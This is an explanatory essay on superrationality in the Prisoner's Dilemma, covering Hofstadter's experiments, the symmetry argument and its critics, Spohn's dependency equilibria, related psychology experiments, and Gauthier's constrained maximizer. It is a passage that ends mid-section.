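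Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, formalize this idea in game theory. They call an action superrationally justifiable if no other action would give any player more, supposing that everyone takes the same action. A player of superrational type is certain that all the others are of that type too, and that they will all take the same justifiable action. But these beliefs don't lead to cooperation by themselves, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate can still get $5 by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a separate assumption that superrational players take the action they expect from the others, whereas Hofstadter thought that players would match each other because they reason alike.

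### Fourteen defected and six cooperated

Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15.

Many of the defectors gave some form of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the game and wanted to cooperate, but he could not justify doing so because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Axelrod saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Gardner, who had published Nozick's piece on Newcomb's problem nine years earlier, said the game was like that problem and defected with a sigh.

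None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reported had used his argument. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sells it. Charles Brenner did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. All six cooperators may have had reasons other than superrationality. Tohmé and Viglizzo mention experimental evidence that people behave more superrationally than rationally, but it has the same problem, because a person who cooperates out of kindness or concern for their reputation makes the same move as a superrational one.

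Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument but still defected. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that with that many cooperators, he would make about three times as much by defecting. He had used his own wavering as evidence about the others, but he did not use his final decision that way. Hofstadter objected that other cool-headed people would be doing the same calculation.

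After seven calls, with five defectors and two cooperators, Hofstadter thought he could extrapolate to a final result of about 14 defectors and 6 cooperators, much as television networks predict elections from a few early returns. He reasoned that the same mixture of pressures acts on everyone. His forecast was accurate, but predicting how a group will split does not show that your own choice is evidence about the others' choices, which the case for cooperating depends on.

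In September, Hofstadter pointed out that the defectors had done worse than they would have if everyone had cooperated, getting $43 each instead of $57. But if only one defector had switched to cooperating, that player would have got just $18.

Hofstadter's experiment tested whether twenty bright people would think of the superrational argument for themselves and trust the others to do so, and most did not. He later wished he had added a paragraph saying that all the players were very rational, that they should ignore morality and guilt, and that everyone had been told the same. Without being told this, his friends had little reason to rely on each other in the way his definition requires, so the experiment was not a clean test of what superrational players would do.

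Hofstadter did not work out how many players would have had to reason alike for cooperating to be the better choice. Suppose that m of the other nineteen will reach whatever answer you reach, c will cooperate anyway and d will defect anyway. Cooperating gets you 3m + 3c, and defecting gets you m + 5c + d. If you treat the m players' answers as going with yours, as Hofstadter did, cooperating is better when 2m is greater than 2c + d. If all the others would defect anyway, you need at least seven players who reason like you. If they would all cooperate anyway, you need at least ten, because defecting gains you more against a cooperator than against a defector. With fewer than seven, even someone who accepted Hofstadter's argument should have defected.

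### Rolling dice

Morgan's coin raised a possibility that the five steps left out. Perhaps the players would do best if each of them cooperated with some probability p. In the two-player game, both cooperate with probability p², you exploit the other player with probability p(1 − p), and both defect with probability (1 − p)². Your expected payoff is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This rises all the way from $1 at p = 0 to $3 at p = 1, so superrational players cooperate for certain.

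That result depends on the payoffs. If T is $10 instead of $5, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the expected payoff is 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about $3.67. Compared with mutual cooperation, each player now gains more from exploiting the other than they lose from being exploited. This happens whenever T + S is greater than 2R. Hofstadter's May column had excluded such payoffs to stop players in the repeated game from profiting by taking turns to exploit each other. Superrational players therefore follow whichever rule is best for each of them if everyone follows it, even when that rule is not to always cooperate.

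The June column opened with the Platonia dilemma, in which an eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers $1 billion to anyone who replies by telegram within 48 hours, provided exactly one of them does. They don't know who the others are, and they may not look for them or agree to share the money. If all twenty reach the same definite answer, the trillionaire gets either twenty telegrams or none, and nobody wins, so solving the puzzle requires a random method such as rolling dice.

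Suppose instead that each of N players replies with probability p. The chance of exactly one reply is

Np(1 − p)^(N − 1),

which is highest when p = 1/N. Twenty superrational players should therefore each roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. The chance of exactly one telegram is 0.95¹⁹, or nearly 38%, and with more players it falls towards 1/e, just under 37%. Each player has a chance of slightly less than 2% of winning the billion.

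Many people objected that if the die comes up wrong, you have nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answered that if you do reply, you never decided to follow the die, because your decision is what you do, whatever you told yourself beforehand. Anyone with weak willpower could imagine a button that rolls the die and then sends the telegram or doesn't, with no way to intervene. This answer fits the rest of his argument, because if your reasoning leads you to reply after a bad roll, it will lead the other nineteen to do so as well.

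The dice let players who reason identically act differently, which is useful when a task needs only one volunteer and nobody can arrange who it will be.

### The Luring Lottery

At the end of the June column, Hofstadter announced a real lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing their number of entries on a postcard. Writing 100 made someone a hundred times as likely to win as writing 1, but it also reduced the prize.

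Hofstadter gave the superrational answer in September. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully and thought seriously about it. Extra entries do less harm than in the Platonia dilemma, because they only reduce the prize, so each reader should be a little more likely to enter. He recommended that each reader roll a die with about 6,667 sides and send a single entry only if a chosen number came up. On average 1.5 people would enter, there would be a 22% chance that nobody did, and the expected prize would be nearly $520,000. With a 10,000-sided die, the expected prize would be about $485,000. If all 10,000 readers sent in one entry each, the prize would be $100.

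He received over 2,000 replies. This is part of his tally:

| Number of entries requested | Replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,133 |
| 2 to 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 46 |
| 1 million | 33 |
| 1 billion | 11 |
| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 9 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) | 14 |

Dozens of other readers tried to go higher. Some covered their postcards in nines or factorial signs, and a few used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted whether anyone could tell which was the largest. He never found out who had won, but the prize was effectively zero.

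Many of the people who asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter thought this was "hogwash". The 1,133 single entries alone would have reduced the prize to about $883. In his view, the real cooperators were the readers who had worked out the right die and rolled it, nearly all of whom would then not have entered. A few wrote to tell him they had done this. He thought people who stayed out without rolling were well-meaning but a bit lazy, and if everyone had done the same, nobody would have won.

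The lottery provides less evidence about superrationality than the letter did. Readers who rolled a die and lost sent in nothing, just like readers who ignored the lottery, so the superrational readers can't be counted. Many of those who wrote down enormous numbers also seem to have cared more about winning than about the money, which Hofstadter had specifically warned his friends against. He had expected the outcome, and it was one reason he was sure the magazine's million dollars was safe.

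### Wolf's dilemma and reverberant doubt

Bob Wolf answered Hofstadter's arguments by inventing another game, which Hofstadter described in the 1985 postscript to the June column. You and nineteen people from your high school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, everyone who didn't push gets nothing.

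Hofstadter thought it was obvious that you should not push. Wolf said he would push without hesitation, even if the other players were all logicians.

Wolf's dilemma differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, and game theorists usually call a game like it a stag hunt. If everyone else holds back, you get $1,000 by holding back and only $100 by pushing the button, so you have no temptation to exploit them. In the two-player version, R is $1,000, T and P are both $100, and S is nothing. As Hofstadter put it, people defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they hope the other player will choose differently, and push the button in Wolf's dilemma because they fear that the other player will.

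It still made Hofstadter less confident in shared reasoning. Suppose you think that one of the twenty might waver, and this makes you waver slightly. If you are typical, all the others are probably wavering too, which is much worse. Somebody now seems likely to push, so you lean further towards pushing, and you realise that everyone else must be doing the same. In the end you all push. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt. He thought clever players might be more vulnerable to it than slow ones, because they would see the danger sooner.

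He did not calculate how much doubt it takes. If each of the other nineteen holds back with probability q, independently of the rest, holding back is worth $1,000 × q¹⁹:

| Chance that each of the others holds back | Chance that all nineteen do | Expected value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | $826 |
| 95% | 38% | $377 |
| 90% | 14% | $135 |
| 88% | 9% | $88 |

Pushing becomes the better choice only when q falls below about 88.6%. At 95%, somebody will probably push, yet holding back is still worth more than three times as much as pushing on average. Players who each think every other player has a 1% chance of pushing should therefore hold back, and they can work out that the others should too. A small doubt would lead them to push only if noticing it made it grow past the threshold. That could well happen among people, but it does not follow from the payoffs.

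Hofstadter raised the stakes in a version with guns. Anyone who pushes the button has a 1 in 10 chance of being shot. If N people hold back, each of them has a 1 in N² chance of being shot. Holding back is safer if at least three others do so, since the risk is then no more than 1 in 16. If all twenty hold back, the risk is 1 in 400. Hofstadter suspected that many people would still push and think they were playing safe.

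Reverberant doubt comes from the same assumption that supports cooperation, which is that you are typical. If you are, any resolve or hesitation you feel is evidence that the others feel it too.

### How far the argument reaches

Nozick's twins and Lewis's prisoners were examples with two people. Hofstadter applied similar reasoning to twenty players and then to 10,000, and argued that they could cooperate in a single round, without contact, even when the others had already moved. In the September column he extended it to everyday decisions, such as whether to vote or to save water in a drought. He wrote that once you know you are a typical member of a group, you should act as if your choice will be multiplied many times over. This is looser than the June argument, because people with similar temperaments and habits only tend to agree, whereas people who do a calculation correctly are bound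 to. The case for cooperating then depends on how strong that tendency is.

The argument also requires the players to be in equivalent positions. Tohmé and Viglizzo illustrate this with a standard game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they go separately. The game has no superrational solution, because one player does best if both choose boxing and the other if both choose ballet.

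The difficulty partly depends on how you describe the options. If the choice is between "my favourite" and "yours", the two positions are equivalent, but making the same choice sends the players to different places. Their best common rule is for each to toss a coin, which brings them together only half the time. They would average 0.75, less than either would get from meeting at the other's favourite. The two distant civilizations face a similar question. One would make paperclips and the other would look after animals, so they do "the same thing" only if both describe it as helping the other side. In his puzzles, Hofstadter has already told the players which options correspond.

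*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to players in unequal positions by repeatedly discarding outcomes that give some player less than they could have guaranteed themselves. The method gives the same answer as Hofstadter's in symmetric games, but it does not always produce an answer in other games.

Demski notes in a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and used particular examples to convey the idea. Hofstadter's players are told how many others are playing and what is at stake, and they never have to work out what a stranger wants or settle a rate of exchange.

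Hofstadter also had doubts about the argument itself. Several clear-headed friends had listened to it and still rejected it, and the logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his own clone. Hofstadter wondered whether believing in superrationality might be like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which you can consistently take to be either true or false. If so, logic alone could not settle the matter, but seeing which societies survived might. He imagined some planets with Type I societies, whose members think it rational to cooperate in a single round with members of Type I societies, and others with Type II societies, whose members think single-round cooperation is never rational, whoever they are facing. With the nuclear arms race in mind, he guessed that Type I societies would last and Type II societies would destroy themselves. His definition would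 allow two Type I civilizations to cooperate without ever meeting, but he did not discuss whether they could offer each other anything.

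## Does reasoning alike give players a reason to cooperate?

Hofstadter was not the first to argue for cooperation from the likeness of the players. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and the philosopher Lawrence Davis in 1977, and compares the players to two good students doing the same sum. Philosophers call it the symmetry argument. It makes three claims:

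1. Rational players in the same position will choose alike.
2. If I cooperated, the other player would cooperate, and if I defected, they would defect.
3. I should therefore cooperate.

Two players who reason alike can reach the same answer even if changing one player's answer would not have changed the other's. In Hofstadter's division problem, you and a stranger both get 39 because that is the correct answer. If you had slipped and written 49, the stranger would presumably still have written 39.

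The same may be true of cooperation, even if Hofstadter was right that it is the rational choice. If he was, two rational players would both cooperate. But a player who defected would be making a mistake, and the other would have no reason to make it too, so the defector would receive T while the other player still cooperated. The symmetry argument can rule this out only with the second half of claim 2, which does not follow from the players' rationality alone.

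Beckmann's (2005) doctoral thesis on reasoning in game theory, *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, treats this as a question about which belief to give up first. You believe that you and the other player are both rational, and you infer that you will choose alike. To imagine making an irrational choice, you have to drop the belief that you are rational. You should then also drop the belief that you will choose alike, since it depended on the first. Keeping it would mean treating a conclusion as more secure than its premise. For an orthodox game theorist, cooperating is the irrational choice, so nothing follows about what the other player would do if you cooperated.

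English conditionals show a similar difference. Anyone who knows that President Kennedy was shot will agree that if Oswald didn't shoot him, somebody else did, but only someone who believes there was a second gunman will agree that if Oswald hadn't shot him, somebody else would have. Likewise, a player who is sure that both will choose alike can say "if I cooperate, the other player is cooperating", but may not be entitled to say "if I were to cooperate, the other player would".

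The second claim is more plausible when the players share more than competence. If two computers run the same program on the same input, a fault in the program will show up in both outputs. Leslie's double in the matching half of the universe would match his mistakes as well as his successes. The second claim therefore requires the players to share whatever would have led them to the other answer, as well as whatever leads them to the right one. Hofstadter's twenty friends were clever but had different habits of thought, and there was little reason to think they were alike in that way.

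The third claim follows quickly from the second if "would" has the sense that matters for decisions, because you are then choosing between the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P). Causal decision theorists deny that "would" has this sense, even when the other player is a replica.

### Davis's defence and Binmore's twins

Davis defended the symmetry argument in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and returned to it in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he argued that under certain conditions, reason prescribes cooperation in a game played only once. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) identifies the argument's premise as a "mirror principle": two people in the same decision situation will act in the same way. As in Hofstadter's version, this leaves only the payoffs for mutual cooperation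 (R) and mutual defection (P) to compare.

This counts somewhat against the dominance argument, since the prospect of getting T is part of the case for defecting. But being certain that you won't get T is different from being unable to get it.

The economist Ken Binmore, who criticised the argument at length in *Playing Fair* (1994), calls it the fallacy of the twins. Beckmann reports his counterexample to the idea that rational players choose alike in every symmetric game. It is a version of the boxing-and-ballet problem in which the players have to do different things:

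| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **You choose B** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If one player chooses A and the other B, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In another equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability ¾. Each then loses ¼ on average, and both would be better off in either equilibrium where one chooses A and the other B. Players in identical positions can therefore do better by acting differently, and standard game theory does not require them to act alike.

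The counterexample refutes the general premise, but Davis needs only the narrower claim that players who reason alike will choose alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma. And two people who reasoned identically, with no way to tell their positions apart, could reach a lopsided equilibrium in Binmore's game only by luck.

Beckmann raises another objection to this narrower premise. If equal rationality forced the players to make the same move, the Prisoner's Dilemma would effectively have only one player, and game theory would be the wrong tool. Leslie accepted much the same consequence for his mirror-image double, and was pleased to find that he seemed to have twice the power he had thought. The one-player description is fair for perfect doubles, whether or not we call their choice a game, but not for two strangers who are merely both rational, since neither decides what the other will do.

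### Finney's case against superrationality

In May 2006 the programmer Hal Finney criticised Hofstadter's argument on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in how technology might transform human life. Another member, Jef Allbright, had asked him why he thought superrationality was wrong. Finney's (2006) reply, *Superrationality*, set out the argument fairly and then gave three objections.

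His first was that hardly anyone finds the argument convincing. As he remembered Hofstadter's column, friends would agree with every step until the last, and then say that since the other player was going to cooperate, they would defect and do really well. People sometimes reject ideas that turn out to be right, but Finney thought they reject bad ideas far more often.

A defender can reply that the argument has had more support than this suggests. Rapoport and Davis had both proposed versions of it, and philosophers are fairly evenly divided over the similar choice in Newcomb's problem. The argument was also supposed to block the friends' last step, because if the players reason alike, the other player will think of defecting too. Still, intelligent people kept taking that step after hearing the argument, which is some evidence that the connection between the players' choices is less obvious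 than Hofstadter thought.

Second, Finney objected that economists reject superrationality. Cooperating is a dominated strategy, and economists regard choosing one as irrational by definition. He asked how game theorists could trust subtler ideas such as Nash equilibrium if they couldn't eliminate dominated strategies. He preferred to accept the academic consensus on difficult questions, and noted that after twenty years no experts were using superrationality to analyse economic problems.

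However, a definition cannot settle whether cooperating is a good idea. The principle of dominance is uncontroversial, even among defenders of superrationality, when the players' choices are unrelated. The dispute is over cases where your choice is evidence of the other player's. Economists who model buyers and sellers in a market rarely need to consider such cases, so their lack of interest in superrationality is weak evidence about how replicas should choose. Finney's policy of deferring to experts is sensible, but the experts on this question include philosophers who disagree with each other.

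Finney's third objection was to the logic of Hofstadter's argument. Symmetry requires both players to make the same move, and mutual defection meets that requirement. Hofstadter assumed that a rational player could choose either move, but in Finney's view he had overlooked a second constraint, dominance, which rules out cooperation and leaves each player only the option to defect.

This shows that symmetry by itself doesn't favour cooperation. But the objection depends on applying dominance first. If you apply symmetry first, it eliminates the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. Dominance needs those outcomes, because it compares your two moves while keeping the other player's move the same. Without them you can only compare R with P, and cooperation wins. Each principle, applied first, removes what the other needs:

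| Applied first | What is left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One move, defecting | Both defect, which satisfies symmetry |
| Symmetry | Two outcomes, R and P | Both cooperate, because R is greater than P |

The only reason Finney gave for starting with dominance was that it is part of the usual definition of rationality. He also cannot say that cooperation is unavailable because rational players defect, since what rational players should do is the question at issue. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) uses both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem to discuss this kind of circularity, where a choice depends on assumptions about that same choice. A defender of symmetry risks the same circularity, because "whatever I decide will be rational, so the other player will decide it too" also takes the result of deliberating as a premise.

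Finney put less weight on his logical objection than on his other two. He said he was no expert in logic, game theory or economics, and that someone might find a flaw in the argument.

Finney also confessed that years earlier he had played Hofstadter's Luring Lottery in the superrational way. He guessed that about 100,000 people would take part and decided that each should enter with a probability of 1 in 100,000. He made up a five-digit number and compared it with one he picked blindly from a book of random numbers. They didn't match, so he stayed out. If Hofstadter's own guess of 10,000 serious readers was right and they had all used Finney's odds, the chance that anybody entered would have been less than 10%. People who agree on the principle can still miss the best result if they disagree about the number of players.

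### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn agreed with Davis that cooperation can be rational in a single round, but thought the argument from the mirror principle was too quick. Mutual defection also satisfies the principle, which includes no theory of rationality to explain why players should prefer one matching outcome to the other. Spohn tried to supply such a theory. He had first thought of it 24 years before his 2007 paper, but had put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

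Spohn started from an older idea of the economist Robert Aumann, who let players coordinate by lottery. The lottery picks a combination of moves, and each player is told only their own move. If nobody can gain by disobeying, the lottery is a correlated equilibrium. This doesn't support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the calculation treats the other player's move as fixed, so a player told to cooperate can still gain by defecting.

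Spohn changed the calculation. Start with a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of moves. From it you can work out how likely the other player is to cooperate if you cooperate, and how likely if you defect. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every move that a player might make has the highest expected payoff, conditional on making it. For any move *a* with a positive probability and any alternative *a′*, this means that

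Σ Pr(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ Pr(*b* | *a′*) × *u*(*a′*, *b*),

where *u* is your payoff and the sums run over the other player's possible moves *b*. The same has to be true for the other player. In effect, both players follow evidential decision theory, and a single distribution has to fit the beliefs of both.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, Spohn found a range of dependency equilibria in which each player cooperates with the same probability, *x*:

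| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
| **You defect** | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

If you cooperate, the chance that the other player does too is (1 + *x*)/2. If you defect, it is *x*/2. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 × (1 + *x*)/2, or 1 + *x*. Defecting is worth 3 × *x*/2 + (1 − *x*/2), which is also 1 + *x*. The two values must be equal for a player who might make either move. For any *x*, your cooperation raises the chance of the other player's by 1/2. That is the break-even point for these payoffs, because defecting gains you 1 whatever the other player does, while their cooperation is worth 2 to you.

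When *x* is ½, both players cooperate 37.5% of the time, both defect 37.5% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. As *x* approaches 1, it approaches 2.

The extreme cases need more care. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other would cooperate if you defected is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Spohn's solution is to approach certainty through distributions in which every outcome has at least a small probability. Here are two examples:

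| | Nearly always cooperate | Nearly always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 98% | 0.01% |
| Only you cooperate | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| Both defect | 1.8% | 98.01% |
| Your expected payoff if you cooperate | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Your expected payoff if you defect | 1.11 | 1.02 |

In the first example, the rare defections usually happen together. If you defect, the other player has probably defected too, so cooperating is better. This pattern can hold however rare defection is, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. In the second example, each player cooperates 1% of the time, independently of the other. Your cooperating is no evidence of what the other player does, so defecting is better, and mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too.

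The difference is in what the players believe about a move they almost never make. This was also the problem with the symmetry argument's second claim, since two players who are sure to match can still disagree about what one would do if the other chose differently. Spohn's definition allows either belief and does not specify which one rational players should have.

Spohn proved that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, which partly answers Finney's worry about discarding the foundations of game theory. He also proved that any definite combination of moves at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation meets that condition in every Prisoner's Dilemma because R is greater than P for both players. In Spohn's example, it is also at least as good for both as any other dependency equilibrium, so players who could expect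 any of these equilibria would have a reason to prefer it. But a player can't infer from this which equilibrium the other expects.

The players also don't need to have the same payoffs or make the same kind of move. This is an advantage over the mirror principle, which Spohn thought was hard to apply outside symmetric situations. If one distant civilization makes paperclips and the other looks after animals, mutual help is a dependency equilibrium, since both prefer it to neither helping. The theory still doesn't explain why either civilization should believe that the other's help is correlated with its own.

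It also doesn't settle how the players divide the gains from cooperation. Some of Spohn's equilibria favour one player, even though the game is symmetric. In one, both players cooperate, both defect, or only the first cooperates, each with probability one third, so the first player cooperates twice as often as the second. The first player's expected payoff is 1, the same as from mutual defection, and the second's is 2. This is still an equilibrium because each player's expected payoff is the same conditional on either move.

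The main objection to the theory is that if Ann's move depends on Bob's, and Bob's on Ann's, they seem to be in a causal loop. Spohn answered that their moves could be correlated because they have a common cause. A person's action results from their beliefs, desires and intentions, and something in the past could have shaped those of both players. He thought that players in this position could either maintain the link between their decisions and rationally cooperate, or break it and defect. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) develops this reply at greater length, using models that include the player's own decision situation as one of the causes.

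A common cause removes the loop, but Nozick's twins also had a common cause, their genes, and he still saw no reason for them to cooperate. And if Ann is free to break the link, she can ask why she shouldn't, since Bob's choice doesn't depend on whether she does. Economists had already raised a similar complaint about conjectural variations, an old theory of competition between two firms in which each expects its rival to respond to its choice, even though both choose at the same time. Spohn acknowledged the resemblance and granted that economists had generally rejected the theory because no such causal dependence exists. He was unsure whether his own reply could rescue the theory.

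The later paper *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* describes simple procedures for players to revise their beliefs step by step until they reach a shared dependency equilibrium.

### What people do in experiments

Many people seem to treat their own choices as signs of things they can't influence, whether or not they should. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then repeat the cold-water test. The students believed that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with better health and a longer life. The experimenters told half of them that people with the healthier type could tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told the other half that such people could tolerate it for less time.

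Most of the students kept their arm in the water for more or less time than before, depending on which suggested a healthy heart. This could not change the type of heart they had. They behaved as the son in Nozick's example would have if he had taken up baseball to get good news about his genes.

In the second experiment, on voting, Quattrone and Tversky asked people to imagine supporting Party A in a country where two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters supported neither. One group read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its supporters would win.

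A single vote was about equally unlikely to change the result in both cases. But if turnout among party supporters was decisive, your decision to vote was a sign that other supporters of Party A would vote too, and that the party would win. People in this group were more willing to vote, and more likely to think their decision would affect whether other supporters voted. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

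The students' notes archived as Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* reasonably object that people may not vote as they say they would on a questionnaire about an imaginary country. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour is an illusion. Anyone who thinks their vote brings other voters to the polls is mistaken, but someone who thinks only that their vote is evidence about people like them may be right, whether or not that evidence is a reason to vote.

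Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people in a Prisoner's Dilemma defected when they knew the other player's move, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it.

If you would defect whether you learned that the other player had cooperated or defected, it seems that you should also defect without knowing. This is an instance of what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle, which these players violated.

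The symmetry argument fits this behaviour better than generosity does. A player who wanted to return a favour had the best opportunity after learning that the other had cooperated, yet learning this led these players to defect. An evidential theorist who thinks the players are similar enough cooperates while the other player's move is unknown, because their own choice may be evidence about it. Once they know the move, their choice can't tell them anything more about it, so they defect.

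Shafir and Tversky gave the less flattering explanation that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. A player might see that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and stop there, without forming a view about whether the two players' choices were linked. The pattern of choices doesn't distinguish this player from one who has followed Davis's argument to the end.

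Habit may explain some cooperation too. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. He thinks the game reminds them of everyday situations in which people meet again and can punish cheats. In experiments on contributing to a shared fund, where giving nothing is equivalent to defecting, about 90% of people give nothing once they have had practice. Experience could weaken a habit of cooperating, or it could teach someone who accepted the symmetry argument that the other players were less like them than they had hoped.

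Experimenters have had real twins play the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that twins cooperate more often than strangers, but there seems to be no suggestion that they do so because of the symmetry argument. Twins usually care about each other, and that alone gives them a reason to cooperate.

The cold-water experiment makes it hard to cite any of this behaviour in support of the symmetry argument. If the same tendency leads people to cooperate with a similar player and to keep an arm in cold water for the sake of a healthy heart, its existence can't show that it is reasonable. Anyone who defends cooperation but thinks the cold-water students were being silly has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that the other player is working through the same decision, which a heart can't do.

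## Can agents cooperate because they can read each other's dispositions or programs?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without relying on the symmetry argument. His players don't need to reason alike, but they must be able to tell who will cooperate in return, so that they can cooperate with those people and defect against everyone else. At about the same time, a few theorists developed a similar idea for computer programs that can read each other.

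### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier was answering a challenge from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which a character called the Foole thinks it can be rational for people to make an agreement and then break it when they would gain more by doing so. Hobbes argued against the Foole, and his remedy was a sovereign who punishes people who break agreements. As Beckmann explains, Gauthier considered this a political solution, and he wanted a moral one that would give people a reason to keep agreements that nobody enforces.

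He contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always maximizes their own utility given what others do, and so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people they expect to cooperate in return and defects against others.

Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes two arguments that Gauthier compared for this case. One takes other people's moves as given, so defecting is dominant and it is better to be a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier rejected this argument because other people's moves depend on the disposition they see in you. The argument he endorsed takes their dispositions as given instead, which makes being a constrained maximizer never worse for you and sometimes better. If your partner is a constrained maximizer, you get R by being one too and P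 by being a straightforward maximizer. If your partner is a straightforward maximizer, you get P either way.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that an earlier version of Gauthier's argument assumed that people are transparent, which real people are not. Gauthier then assumed only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly reliably but not with certainty.

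### How visible do dispositions have to be?

With translucent people, constraint has a cost, because a constrained maximizer will sometimes cooperate with a cheat. To compare the cost with the benefit, Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that T is 1, R is u″, P is u′ and S is 0. The calculation also uses three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population;
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate;
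- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to see the danger and cooperates alone.

In all other meetings both players defect and get u′. A constrained maximizer therefore starts from u′, gains u″ − u′ with probability rp, and loses u′ with probability (1 − r)q. Their expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u′, and gains 1 − u′ by exploiting a constrained maximizer, which happens with probability rq:

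u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger. Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two agents gain by cooperating. The second reflects the losses constrained maximizers suffer when cheats exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

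If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, which sum to 3. Constrained maximizers therefore do better only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other (p) as to be exploited by a straightforward maximizer (q). With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximizers average 0.433 and straightforward maximizers 0.400. If q rises to 0.4, constrained maximizers average 0.400 and straightforward maximizers 0.467.

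With the same payoffs, the threshold for other populations is 1 + 1/r:

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

If p/q is 4, constrained maximizers do better only when they already make up more than a third of the population. People who chose their dispositions by results could therefore settle into a society of constrained maximizers or a society of cheats, rather like Hofstadter's Type I and Type II societies. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person entering a population that simply follows rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat r as fixed.

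Gauthier's calculation also leaves out the case where only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. That one cooperates and gets nothing, while the other defects and gets 1. Franssen added this accidental exploitation to the model. With the payoffs above, it doesn't harm constrained maximizers as a group, because the two players average 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each would get if neither recognised the other. It would harm them if u′ were above 1/2.

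### Can it be irrational to act on a rational disposition?

Suppose you have become a constrained maximizer, and your partner has noticed and is therefore about to cooperate. You will now get 2/3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so why not defect?

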